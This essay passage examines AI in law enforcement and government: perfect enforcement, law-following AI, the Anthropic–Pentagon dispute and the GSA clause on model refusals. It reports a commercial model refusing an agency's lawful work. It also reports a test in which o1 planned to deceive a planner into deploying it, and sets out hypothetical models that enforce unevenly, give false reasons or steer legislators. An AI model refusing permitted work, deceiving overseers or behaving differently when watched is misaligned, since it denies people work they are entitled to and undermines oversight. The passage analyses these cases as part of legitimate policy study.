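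It was not a case of correct enforcement either. EFDPO, a federation of data protection officers, pointed out that the GDPR requires someone to verify each claim for damages individually, and that to its knowledge nobody had done so. If some of the letters demanded money that nobody owed, their recipients suffered from wrong claims made in bulk, which is a much more ordinary problem than a law applied too well. The remedy is to check the claims.

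### Protest, reform and moral judgement

Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, objects to perfect enforcement on political grounds. He argues that enforcement is partial today because people and their organisations have limited attention and capacity, and that AI agents working at superhuman speed could remove this limit. The agents could then suppress resistance to unjust laws, including civil disobedience, for instance by policing everything people write online. Kolt adds that people who want to change a law by lawful means could face sanctions before a court hears their challenge.

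Civil disobedience is the deliberate, usually public breaking of a law in protest. Many protesters expect arrest, and a trial can bring their cause more attention, so certain punishment would not by itself end it. Quiet disobedience is more vulnerable to perfect enforcement. If people break a law unobserved for years and no harm follows, their experience becomes evidence against the law, and perfect enforcement would prevent anyone from gathering that evidence.

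Prevention threatens protest more than punishment does. Günther (2026), in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, contrasts a speed bump, which a driver can still take too fast and damage the car, with a device that holds the car to the speed limit whatever the driver wants. A protester can break a rule that the police always enforce and then argue in court that the rule is invalid. If software makes the breach impossible, there is no trial at which to make that argument. The same concern applies to AI agents designed to follow the law themselves. Lawfare's *Proceedings* compares their automated compliance to perfect enforcement and concludes that, for many laws at least, the agents should probably not obey "perfectly".

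Günther criticises two ideals that he thinks AI encourages: the perfect law, which gives a single correct answer for every situation, and perfect compliance, in which nobody deviates. The "microdirective", an idea from the legal scholars Casey and Niblett, combines both. The legislature would set only a goal, such as safe and smooth traffic, and a computer would turn it into a personal order. In Casey and Niblett's example, one motorist gets a speed limit of 51.2 miles per hour, calculated from the length of their driving experience, the weather, and the day and minute of the trip.

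Günther objects that only the state would know everyone's directives. Citizens could no longer put themselves in one another's position, and their solidarity would break down. Lawmaking would also move from the legislature to the executive, which deals with individual cases. Without shared knowledge of the directives, citizens would also find it harder to tell whether the law is applied faithfully. Two drivers who face the same speed limit can compare their fines and notice if the police treat one of them worse. If one has a limit of 51.2 and the other 48.7, neither can tell whether the difference reflects driving experience or a factor the law excludes, such as where they live.

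Günther also warns that people who no longer decide whether to comply will lose their capacity for moral judgement, including the ability to criticise the law itself. He supports this prediction with other scholars' arguments rather than measurements. A driver whose car cannot speed still has plenty of other moral decisions to make. Günther accepts that this is a matter of degree, and that it would be hard to object publicly to a device that stops a drunk driver from starting the car. His concern is more persuasive if such devices come to enforce most of the rules people live by.

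### What the gaps protect

Gaps in enforcement protect powerful companies as well as the protesters and careless drivers whom critics of perfect enforcement tend to have in mind. In real-time bidding, companies auction advertising space while a web page loads, and many bidders receive data about the visitor. *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (2025) attributes large-scale breaches of the GDPR in this industry mostly to weak enforcement. Regulators would have to act against many companies at once and then contest their appeals in slow courts. The Irish regulator is short of staff, and critics accuse it of preferring light-touch regulation.

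Comparing this with the Austrian letters suggests that cheaper detection may not close the gaps evenly. A lawyer with a web crawler can demand €190 from a pharmacy at almost no cost, and the pharmacy may well pay to avoid trouble. An advertising company will appeal, and using AI to find the breach doesn't shorten the appeal. Automated enforcement could therefore become nearly complete against small offenders while large ones carry on as before.

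Gaps in enforcement can also keep bad laws in force, because few people campaign against a rule that hardly ever affects them. Günther quotes the legal scholar Christina Mulligan, who predicted the opposite, that perfect enforcement would make it harder to build momentum against unjust laws. Traffic cameras offer some evidence that enforcement provokes resistance. Lawfare's *Proceedings* cites them as a case where people resent strict enforcement even of laws they approve of. One example behind that claim is a speed camera in Zurich that the city scrapped after it had issued millions in fines. However, scrapping a camera does not repeal a speed limit. Both predictions may hold, but for different laws. Speeding fines reach a large share of voters, who can complain effectively, whereas strict enforcement against a small and unpopular group may provoke no complaint that legislators would notice.

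Courts can also resist full enforcement. In *Rethinking the Key Role of Private Antitrust Enforcement*, a study of American competition law, Lancieri (2025) argues that too little private litigation leaves the law exposed to firms that exploit the political system for their own benefit, while too much may provoke the kind of judicial hostility that has helped weaken the law in recent decades. If this pattern holds in other areas of law, perfect enforcement of a rule could lead judges to narrow it, so applying the law correctly would end up changing it.

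Preventing selective prosecution is perhaps the best reason to close enforcement gaps. When 45% of websites break a rule and officials can pursue only a few, the officials who pick the cases have more power than the people who wrote the rule. Sanctioning every breach would take that power away. But an AI system that detected every breach and let officials choose which ones to sanction would make selective prosecution much worse. If the police detect 2% of speeding trips, an official who wants to punish a critic usually has to wait a long time for a chance. With a complete record of everyone's breaches, the official can look up the critic's the same day. Kolt similarly fears that companies and authoritarian governments that control AI agents could direct them to enforce a law only when it suits them. During a partial rollout, complete detection could easily arrive years before complete sanctioning.

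### Lower fines, fewer cases, written leniency or repeal

A legislature that wanted to keep the average burden on offenders the same could lower the fine as detection improved. With certain detection, a $4 fine costs an offender as much on average as a $200 fine does with a 2% chance of detection. Polinsky and Shavell (1992), in *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines*, showed that the best fine rises with enforcement costs that grow with the number of offenders, so the fine should also fall if AI makes each case cheaper to handle.

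The reduction has to vary by offence. Dividing every fine by fifty would cut a $1,000 fine to $20, and if the police already caught half of those offenders, the expected penalty would drop from $500 to $20. Stigler warned that penalties need to rise with the seriousness of the offence, since a thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. Some sanctions also cannot be divided, such as a criminal record or the loss of a driving licence after several offences. Drivers who pay $4 every time they speed may come to see it as the price of speeding. Hart, as Dan-Cohen recounts, insisted that a fine differs from a tax because it marks a breach of duty, and a very small, certain fine makes that difference harder to see.

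A limit on enforcement would keep the $200 fine but let the model check only a random 2% of trips. Out of 10,000 speeding trips, 200 would be fined, raising $40,000, the same amount as a $4 fine on every speeding trip. Random selection prevents officials from picking their targets, though each fined driver will ask why the others paid nothing. Random checks would be a poor method for assaults, because victims reasonably expect the police to pursue every case.

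Budgets used to impose such a limit without anyone planning it. In future, a legislature would have to cap the number of cases instead of the money. An agency with $10,000 can process 200 cases at $50 each, or 20,000 at fifty cents. Without a cap, it would probably process them all. Stigler complained that enforcement agencies justify their budgets by listing the cases they have settled, and don't fully count the costs they impose on the people they regulate. A cap on the agency would also not restrain private enforcers like the Austrian lawyer.

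Written leniency rules work best where the old gap in enforcement reflected a policy. The benefits office could publish a rule that a first report up to three days late leads only to a warning. Stigler's reasoning supports this, because first offenders may have acted almost by accident and are unlikely to repeat the offence whatever the penalty. Publishing the rule would help claimants who didn't know they could ask for leniency. It would also move the effective deadline to day thirteen, and the legislature should either accept that change openly or reject the rule. No list of exceptions will cover every case that a sensible caseworker would have let go, so the office would still need someone with authority to waive a demand for an unlisted reason.

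Legislatures should repeal a rule that nobody would want officials to apply every time. Merane and Stremitzer expect automated enforcement to pressure policymakers to adjust legal rules, but that adjustment could come late, since by their own figures behaviour in Austria changed within three months, and legislation often takes years. A legislature could avoid the delay by permitting automated detection under a statute only after voting again on the duty and the penalty, this time assuming that the authorities would catch every violator.

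## When orders, the law and a developer's policies conflict

A legislature can vote for automated enforcement, but other people will run the system and a developer will have trained it. An AI official could therefore be subject to its superior's orders, the law and the developer's policies. The superior, such as the head of the benefits office, gives it orders, and the law limits what those orders may be. The developer sets policies on what customers may do with the model and also trains it to refuse certain requests.

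If the head of the office tells the model to demand $300 from the claimant who owes at most $200, the model has to choose between obeying its superior and following the law. In other cases the law allows a request, but the developer has trained the model to refuse it. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic worked with the government to solve the problem, and nothing suggests that the agency thought the refusals were malicious. Presumably the model, which Anthropic had trained for the general public, treated the agency's normal work as dangerous.

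### The argument for law-following AI

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to their principals only within the law. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen", which would carry out an illegal order or use illegal means to carry out a lawful one. At present only people and organisations have legal duties, so an agent that empties a stranger's bank account has not, strictly speaking, broken the law. They want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents and to require developers to design agents that comply with those duties.

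The argument for using such agents in government runs roughly as follows.

- P1: People in power need others to carry out their orders, and some of those others refuse unlawful ones.
- P2: An AI agent built only to obey will not refuse. Nobody can jail it, sue it or take away its pension.
- P3: Courts can't fully make up for the missing refusals afterwards, because legal remedies against governments are weak.
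- P4: AI agents can recognise unlawful orders well enough to refuse them.
- Conclusion: Governments should use only agents designed to refuse unlawful orders.

In October 1973, President Nixon ordered the dismissal of Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead of carrying out the order, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line dismissed Cox the same evening. The refusals didn't prevent the dismissal, but they caused such an outcry that Nixon's administration appointed a new prosecutor within two weeks. An AI agent's refusal would need to be just as public to have the same effect. If it appears only in a log that the superior controls, the superior can give the job to another system without anyone else finding out.

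However, officials often fail to refuse unlawful orders. Robodebt ran for years even though some officials had warned that it needed a change in the law. An obedient AI would have been no worse than most of the people who ran it.

The number of people involved also matters. Suppose an unlawful order has to pass through 20 officials, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real officials take their cue from one another, so the true figure would be lower. But if identical copies of one model hold all 20 posts and always respond alike, the chance is 5%. A developer could train the model to refuse that kind of order nearly every time, or never, so the check would depend on one company's decisions rather than those of 20 officials.

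P2 is true by definition of an agent built only to obey, but the models now on sale refuse even many lawful requests. The absence of fear can also make refusal more reliable, because a superior can threaten a caseworker with dismissal, but that threat doesn't work on a model. The pressure then falls on the developer, which could lose contracts.

O'Keefe and colleagues support P3 by pointing to immunity doctrines, which often protect officials and the state from liability. A bank that must pay for its agent's frauds has a reason to buy an honest agent, but a government department with immunity may not. Courts can still act quickly against a government. When Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March 2026, a judge blocked the measures against the company within about three weeks. But Anthropic had billions of dollars at stake and could afford the lawsuit. Robodebt's victims waited until 2020 for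 a settlement. A claimant who owes nothing may still pay a $200 demand because contesting it costs more. P3 is therefore most persuasive for small wrongs against people with little money.

The evidence for P4 is good where the law is clear but poor where it is disputed. GPT-5 applied the Wyoming rule on car accidents perfectly, but other models changed their answers when researchers reworded a question. O'Keefe and colleagues expect future agents to look up current law and consult lawyers in hard cases. That would help less if an agent saw only part of a plan. An official who wants an unlawful list of protesters could divide the work so that no single request looks unlawful, asking one agent to extract names from a petition, another to collect number plates near a march, and another to merge two tables.

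It also matters which laws the agent must follow. O'Keefe and colleagues want a broad set, and give core parts of constitutional and criminal law as examples. An agent that followed only those core parts might have carried out Robodebt without objection, because the scheme's income averaging conflicted with ordinary benefits legislation. Requiring the agent to follow every regulation would catch such cases, but also give it many more disputed questions to decide.

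### When government lawyers and courts disagree

An agent that refuses unlawful orders needs a rule for deciding whose view of the law to accept. In the United States, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel writes opinions that the rest of the executive branch normally treats as binding. In August 2002 it advised that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as intense as the pain of serious injury, such as organ failure. The office withdrew that opinion in 2004, but an agent that deferred to government lawyers would have accepted the narrow definition for almost two years. A government could get such an agent to follow unlawful orders by having its own lawyers declare them lawful.

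If the agent relies on its own reading instead, its developer gains influence over the law, because training affects how a model interprets a standard. This would be hard to justify to voters, who did not choose the developer. Waiting for a court to rule avoids both problems, but most orders reach officials before any court has considered them.

One compromise is for the agent to obey court orders and refuse other orders only when no competent court would let them stand. Under the earlier definition, these are orders outside P(x), the set of decisions the law permits. The agent would refuse an order to demand $300 from the claimant but carry out an order to demand $200, even if its own reading of the law favoured $100.

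This rule would let some unlawful orders through. If the agent accepts any legal argument with at least a 20% chance of succeeding in court, and its estimates are accurate, four in five of the orders closest to that threshold will be unlawful. That may be tolerable for a $200 demand, which the office can refund. It is much harder to accept for an order to deport someone or destroy records, so the threshold should rise with the harm that a later ruling could not undo.

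### AI and presidential control

Even if every order were lawful, AI could change who controls the government. In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Goldsmith discusses this possibility with Alan Rozenshtein, a fellow law professor, who expects AI to greatly increase the president's control of the executive branch within three to five years. Rozenshtein argues that the main limit on this control today is practical, because no president can supervise the branch's approximately three million civilian employees. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would give orders as president and find that nothing happened.

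In Rozenshtein's scenario, officials would have to clear their decisions with an "oracle", an AI system trained on the president's speeches and other public statements. White House staff would regularly show the president a sample of the oracle's decisions and use the president's comments to correct it. AI could also decide individual cases, such as benefit and immigration claims. Rozenshtein estimates that such decisions make up about 99% of the executive branch's work by volume, though not by importance.

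Goldsmith doubts that a president's preferences are stable enough for an oracle to learn. He gives the example of a second military strike on a suspected drug boat, which President Trump said he would not have wanted. Rozenshtein thought that Trump would have ordered it if he had expected no bad publicity. If Goldsmith and Rozenshtein can't be sure what a president wanted in such a prominent case, an oracle could easily get it wrong. Rozenshtein replies that the oracle only has to do better than today's officials, and would be most useful for routine decisions that political appointees have no time to check. He adds that even a 10% increase in a president's power would matter a great deal.

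There is a good democratic argument for such control. If a president wins an election after promising to treat sick claimants leniently, but caseworkers keep rejecting hospital letters, voters do not get the policy they chose. A model that applied the president's published reading of "good cause" could deliver that policy immediately, and could apply a stricter lawful reading after the next election. Courts and voters can challenge a published reading, unlike a secret loyalty.

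The resistance Truman described can delay lawful orders as well as unlawful ones. A law-following AI would carry out lawful orders promptly and refuse unlawful ones, so it would obey the elected legislature as well as the president. But the president can lawfully influence only the choices that the law leaves open. If the law entitles a claimant to a decision based on her own evidence, the AI may not consider a prediction of what the president would think of her.

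Goldsmith also raises a practical drawback of greater control. Officials who discuss a policy may discover facts that the president didn't know. An oracle trained on the president's past statements might approve a plan that the president would have dropped after hearing from the officials who had to carry it out.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, a superior's wishes conflicted with a developer's policy. The Pentagon had used Claude under a policy that allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 it told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept those two prohibitions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In January 2026 the defense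 secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's contracts for AI services.

Anthropic argued that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On this view, a mass surveillance programme could be lawful only because legislators hadn't foreseen it. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons on technical rather than legal grounds, saying Claude was not reliable enough. Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but said the department had other suppliers that would never hold a veto over it.

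On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Those threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

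The Pentagon and Anthropic disputed whether the company had wanted a veto. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, said the company's leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a restriction. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, denied under oath that it had sought a role in approving operations. *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules* quotes contract language that she said the company had offered, disclaiming "any right to control or veto lawful Department of War operational decision-making". The restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not switch off a deployed model, and because it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, it might never have known if the Pentagon had broken a restriction.

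In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled mostly in Anthropic's favour. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair procedure. She also found that the company was not a supply chain risk under the statute Hegseth had used, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. But she accepted that the Pentagon could buy its AI from whomever it liked.

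The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supported the government in a related case, responded that a company embedded in military systems cannot reserve "a private veto over lawful operations". It argued that officials answerable to the public should set the terms of war. That argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but it does not justify stopping a contractor from using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

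In the related case, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one on 25 September to uphold a designation made under a different statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Judge Gregory Katsas found that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design to prevent it from performing national-security functions" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court held that the secretary was responsible for weighing the risks of a new technology.

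On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December, Anthropic had won under one statute and lost under another. The September decision lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its work, and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) had already described the Pentagon's plans to replace Claude on classified systems.

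A law-following AI would not have resolved this dispute in Anthropic's favour. An agent that refuses only illegal orders is compatible with a contract for "any lawful use", and would carry out mass surveillance if the law allowed it. But Katsas's reasoning could also count against law-following AI. If the Pentagon's lawyers approved an operation and the agent refused because it interpreted the law differently, the department could say that the developer had designed the agent to withhold a function the department needed. A developer that built such an agent without being legally required to would be taking a commercial risk. This supports O'Keefe and colleagues' view that the law should require the design, though a legislature would have to impose that requirement on a government that may not want it.

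### The procurement clause

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for much of the federal government, tried to write a similar demand into its contracts. The draft in GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gave the government a licence to use a supplier's AI for "any lawful Government purpose". Under the draft, the AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" on the basis of the supplier's "discretionary policies", but the supplier would not have to retrain the model or change its weights, the numbers that training produces.

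That exception makes the ban on refusals hard to apply. A supplier that blocks requests with a separate filter could switch the filter off. If training has made the model itself refuse, the refusal seems to break the ban, but the supplier does not have to undo that training. A refusal based on a statute would presumably be allowed, since obeying a statute is not discretionary. But if the agency's lawyers thought the statute permitted the request, they could call the refusal a discretionary policy, and someone would again have to decide what the law means.

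An agency and a supplier could agree to change the licence for a particular order, so the draft was less rigid than its central sentence suggests. The draft also required AI systems to summarise the steps between input and output. These summaries could help a reviewer work out why a model had refused a caseworker's request or complied with an unlawful one.

GSA published this draft on 6 March 2026, a week after Trump's order against Anthropic, and replaced it on 17 June (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). Crowell & Moring, the law firm that published *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), describes the June version as pulling back from the "any lawful Government purpose" licence. GSA then issued a version that officials could use immediately, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will,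 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). That version took effect on 19 October and included changes that industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Suppliers' current obligations therefore cannot be inferred from the March wording, which is evidence only of what GSA first wanted.

### Cruel laws and popular orders

Two hypothetical orders show why it matters which authority a model obeys when law and justice differ. In the first, the legislature has removed "good cause" from the benefit norm and requires the office to recover every overpayment within 14 days. The head of the office gives the model a lawful but cruel order to send repayment demands to 300 claimants who are dying in hospital.

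In the other case, a minister orders the model to write off 40,000 debts of $200 each a month before an election. Under the statute, claimants "must" repay, and the minister has no power to waive this. The order costs the public $8 million, but it is popular, and probably nobody has lost enough to sue. Remedies after the fact are weak even though the government has harmed no particular person.

A model that obeys its superior will carry out both orders, while one that obeys the law will send the 300 demands and refuse the write-off. It can be right to apply a harsh law that an elected legislature passed, because an official who refuses replaces the voters' choice with their own, and a model that refuses does so in every office that uses it. Applying the law predictably may also show voters what they have voted for. But dying claimants can't wait for the next election, and the argument is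 weaker still where people cannot vote the legislature out, since Hart's judges under the Nazi regime could have used the same defence.

Proposals to align AI with law do not fully resolve this difficulty. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) propose designing AI systems to comply with legal rules that come from legitimate institutions and processes. That condition would exclude a decree from a body with no authority to make it, but not the 14-day rule, because a legislature can follow a proper process and still pass a cruel law. Under law-following AI, an agent must refuse unlawful orders, but it could also be allowed to refuse some lawful ones.

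Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, allows Claude to openly decline to take part in something it finds wrong, but says it should generally prefer raising concerns or declining to more drastic action. The constitution describes conscience and basic decency as a backstop in case the law permits something morally catastrophic or the law itself deteriorates. It compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models and allows for specialised models that do not fully fit it. An agency that buys a specialised model would need to ask which of these rules apply.

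The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's rules come first, then the instructions of the business that deploys the model, then the user's. The model must not engage in illegal activity, but it should not take it upon itself to enforce law or morality, for example by whistleblowing. OpenAI also rules out using its models for persecution or mass surveillance, and makes no exception where the law permits them.

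Under either document, the model should refuse the write-off if it recognises that the order is unlawful, although Anthropic relies more on judgement and OpenAI more on an explicit rule. The 300 demands are harder to classify. They are cruel, but demanding money that the claimants owe is probably not morally catastrophic and is not persecution in the ordinary sense, so both models might well send them. Developers wrote these backstops for atrocities, but most unjust laws do smaller harm to more people.

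A model with more freedom to refuse unjust orders could protect the 300 claimants, but it might also break the law by approving the write-off to help poor people. Its idea of cruelty would also come from its developer. People who dislike the 14-day rule can campaign to repeal it, but they have no vote on how a company trains its models.

The model could instead stop and refer the order to a human. For the write-off, it would ask a lawyer a single legal question, which the lawyer could answer in an afternoon. The minister could then ask the legislature for the power to cancel the debts. For the 300 demands, an official would have to look at each file before signing, which would take 50 hours at ten minutes a file. The official might find unlisted reasons for delay or decide to ask the legislature for an exception.

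Referral also reduces the harm from the model's mistakes. Suppose a model receives 10,000 orders a year, of which 100 are unlawful. If it recognises 90% of the unlawful orders and wrongly objects to 2% of the lawful ones, it will object to 90 unlawful orders and 198 lawful ones. If it refuses them all, 198 lawful orders go undone. If it refers them to a person, that person can release the 198 lawful orders after a delay and stop the 90 unlawful ones.

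If the minister who ordered the write-off can also approve it, the referral adds only a signature. It should go to someone the minister cannot easily dismiss, such as an independent inspector or, if the question is important enough, a court. The reviewer also needs enough time to read the files.

When the answer comes back, the model should treat the two orders differently. The minister's insistence does not make the write-off lawful, so the model should keep refusing until a court upholds the order or the legislature changes the statute. If the reviewer confirms that the 300 demands are lawful, the model could still decline to write them, without obstructing the office. Officials would then have to write the letters themselves, and any of them could refuse.

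## Conditions for an alignment that does not distort the law

A model that refuses unlawful orders could still distort the law, for example by deciding cases on facts that the law excludes or applying a rule after its repeal. The eight conditions below describe what a system would have to do to avoid this. They draw on legal theory, alignment research and past failures, and no court, government or standards body has adopted them. The first two restate the working definition of distortion, and an office could meet both and still fail the other six.

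The benefits office example includes a breach of each condition. The claimant with the hospital stay may owe nothing, $100 or $200, depending on how an official reads the norm.

1. Every decision stays within what the law permits, so that a competent court would let it stand. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, treat compliance with the law as a lower bound for safe and ethical AI, necessary but not sufficient. A model breaks this condition if it adds a $20 handling charge to the claimant's $200 because the office's other letters include one. The statute provides for no such charge, and she cannot owe $220 on any reading.

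2. Facts that the law excludes do not change the decision. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, a June paper against aligning AI with people's preferences, describe the rule of law as the predictable and impersonal application of rules. A model breaks this condition if it accepts a letter from a private clinic and rejects an identical letter from a public hospital.

3. The system enforces a law equally hard whether or not its training disposes it to favour that law, except where a narrow, published ground allows it to refuse. Kolt and colleagues warn that AI systems that choose which laws to follow could undermine the equal application of law. But they also insist that AI should not comply with laws that support genocide or slavery, hence the exception. Suppose a model trained to be gentle with debtors asks three rounds of questions before it demands a repayment, but fines employers for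 underpaying staff on the strength of one payslip. Each step may be lawful, but the model is enforcing one law harder than the other.

4. Discretion stays with whoever the law gives it to. American agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, contains a similar limit. As Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, explains, an agent who should realise that an instruction has conflicting readings must ordinarily ask before acting. The benefit norm leaves the repayment timetable to the official. If the model writes "within three months" into every letter and the caseworker sees only the finished letter, the model has made a choice that belonged to the caseworker.

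5. The reasons the system gives are the reasons that decided the case. American administrative law often makes the legality of a decision depend on the reasons the agency gave for it. But as Grimmelmann and colleagues point out, a language model can produce persuasive legal prose without doing the legal reasoning. Suppose the letter to the claimant says she lost because she waited six weeks after leaving hospital, when spelling mistakes in her own letter had tipped the decision. She would contest the six weeks on appeal and might well lose, because the delay is a lawful reason.

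6. Amendments, repeals and court orders take effect as soon as the law says they do. Kolt and colleagues count it as an advantage of aligning AI with law that legislatures and courts keep the target up to date, though they add that some technical methods can respond to a change faster than others. Suppose the legislature extends the deadline to fourteen days for pay rises from 1 May onwards. A model trained on years of ten-day decisions might still call a report on day twelve late. It would make the opposite mistake if it gave fourteen days to someone whose pay rose in March.

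7. The system does not steer the people who make the law. It can answer legislators' questions, but it does not select facts or time its enforcement to get the law it favours. Kolt and colleagues describe a circle in which AI systems shape the laws that govern AI without any legitimate authority to do so, and compare it to an industry capturing its regulator. A model breaks this condition if legislators ask how the deadline is working and its report describes forty claimants who were in hospital but leaves out 4,000 who had no excuse.

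8. The system behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching. Boeglin recounts a 2024 test in which researchers told OpenAI's o1 model to maximise economic growth at all costs. The model set out to convince a fictional urban planner that it shared the planner's concern for sustainability, so that the planner would deploy it. A benefits model breaks this condition if it accepts hospital letters in files that look like an auditor's sample and rejects them in the rest. Evidence that a system meets the other seven conditions would then be worth little, because it all comes from watching.

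### Where the conditions collide

Ignoring excluded facts can conflict with equity, which here means departing from a general rule when applying it would cause an injustice its makers did not foresee. Suppose the statute tells officials to disregard a claimant's finances when they decide whether she had good cause for reporting late. One claimant reports three weeks late because her landlord evicted her over unpaid rent and she was sleeping in her car. Many caseworkers would want to excuse her, but her reason is hard to separate from her finances. A model that followed the statute strictly might demand the money.

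A legislature can remove much of this conflict by letting officials waive repayment in cases of severe hardship. Hardship then becomes a relevant fact, and the system only has to treat similar hardship alike. The law already does something similar when it excuses some offences committed out of necessity.

Even when an official has the power to waive a debt, a model that refers claimants to that official may notice hardship more often in fluent letters than in halting ones. The chance of help then depends on how well a claimant writes, which the law excludes from consideration. If the model referred no one, claimants would be treated equally, but none would be helped. It would be better for the office to ask every claimant the same direct question about hardship, so that the model does not have to detect it in a letter. Until the office does that, helping some claimants unevenly is probably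 better than helping none.

The third condition, on equal enforcement, conflicts with conscience. Any ground for refusal that is narrow enough to publish will leave out some laws that a decent official would hate to apply. Kolt and colleagues think an AI should clearly refuse to apply laws that support racial discrimination, but find it harder to say what it should do about a tax law that mainly harms a minority too weak to get it repealed. They suggest international human rights law as one ground for refusal. If the legislature cut the reporting deadline to five days for claimants born abroad, that ground might well cover the change, but lawyers could disagree, and the model would have to interpret a standard at least as open as "good cause".

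Human officials often respond to such laws by delaying, for example by mislaying a file or asking for one more document. A model that met the condition could not do this. It would have to refuse openly or enforce the law as it enforces any other, and some people would suffer as a result. Kolt and colleagues warn that AI systems that never resisted the law would also create problems. But quiet resistance is a bad solution because claimants could not rely on it, courts could not review it, and the same habit could weaken laws that protect tenants or workers.

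Open refusal also has a drawback. If every office uses the same model, its refusal suspends the law across the country until officials do the work by hand or the legislature gives way, which comes close to steering lawmakers.

Applying new law at once can also conflict with resisting unlawful commands. Suppose a minister announces that illness no longer counts as good cause, although only the legislature can change the norm. The announcement has no legal effect, but somebody has to establish that it is invalid, and that takes time. An office that decides 100,000 late-report cases a year decides about 1,900 a week. If its model applied the announcement immediately, it could wrong every sick claimant in that week's cases. If the model waited a week to verify every change, it would keep applying repealed rules for a week after each genuine amendment.

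The office could instead hold the affected cases until someone has confirmed the change. Waiting does little harm when the office is asking for money, but it can do a great deal of harm when a claimant is waiting for it. The system also cannot rely on a fixed test of validity, because a legal system can change what Hart called its "secondary rules", the rules about how to make and change other rules. If the legislature lawfully gave the minister this power next year, a model that still rejected the minister's announcements would fail to apply valid law.

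### Whether an alignment can be neutral about interpretation

All eight conditions depend on some account of what the law means, and interpretations based on text, intention, purpose and practice can differ. A neutral alignment would favour none of these approaches.

Giving the model no method of interpretation is the simplest approach, but it would not make the model neutral. When He and colleagues tested models without one, the models' judgements were often closest to strategies that widen a rule's scope, and least like a canon against supplying what the text omits. The benefit norm, for example, sets no second deadline for claimants who have recovered from an illness. Someone following that canon would not add one, which would help the claimant, but a model that leans towards broad readings might. The models in the study judged principles written for a chatbot, so they might lean differently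 on a statute.

Another hope is that machines could interpret laws by following textualism, which decides by the words of a law. *AI and the Law*, a newsletter digest, reports an argument by Jack Kieffaber that textualists must approve of "Judge.AI", a system that interprets and applies statutes in place of a human. Even if the argument succeeds, it applies only to textualists. People who read statutes by their purpose reject textualism and would not consider the machine neutral. A textualist can also reject the system, because a constitution can give human judges the authority to declare what a text means, however well a machine reads it.

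A model could instead combine the theories. Suppose text and intention point to $200 for the claimant, purpose points to $100, and settled practice points to $0. The average is $125, which none of the theories supports. A vote gives $200, but only if practice is counted once. Counting the practice of caseworkers and the practice of courts separately would produce a tie between $200 and $0 if both excused her.

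The most promising approach is to let the model decide only where every serious theory gives the same answer, and to refer the other cases to a person. A claimant who reports on day fifty without any excuse, for example, loses under every such theory. This approach is about as close to neutral as an alignment can get. But somebody still has to choose which theories are serious, and the office has to either deduct the money or leave it with claimants while the other cases wait. Delay favours whichever side holds the money.

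In disputed cases, then, Coan and Surden are right that AI changes where judgement is exercised but does not remove it. Kolt and colleagues list the method of interpretation among the decisions designers must make, alongside which country's law applies. Since somebody must choose the interpretation, it is better for the law to determine who. A model can be aligned to follow an interpreter the law designates, such as an appeal court whose rulings bind the office. If that court rejects the $200 reading, the model should drop it, even if its training favours it.

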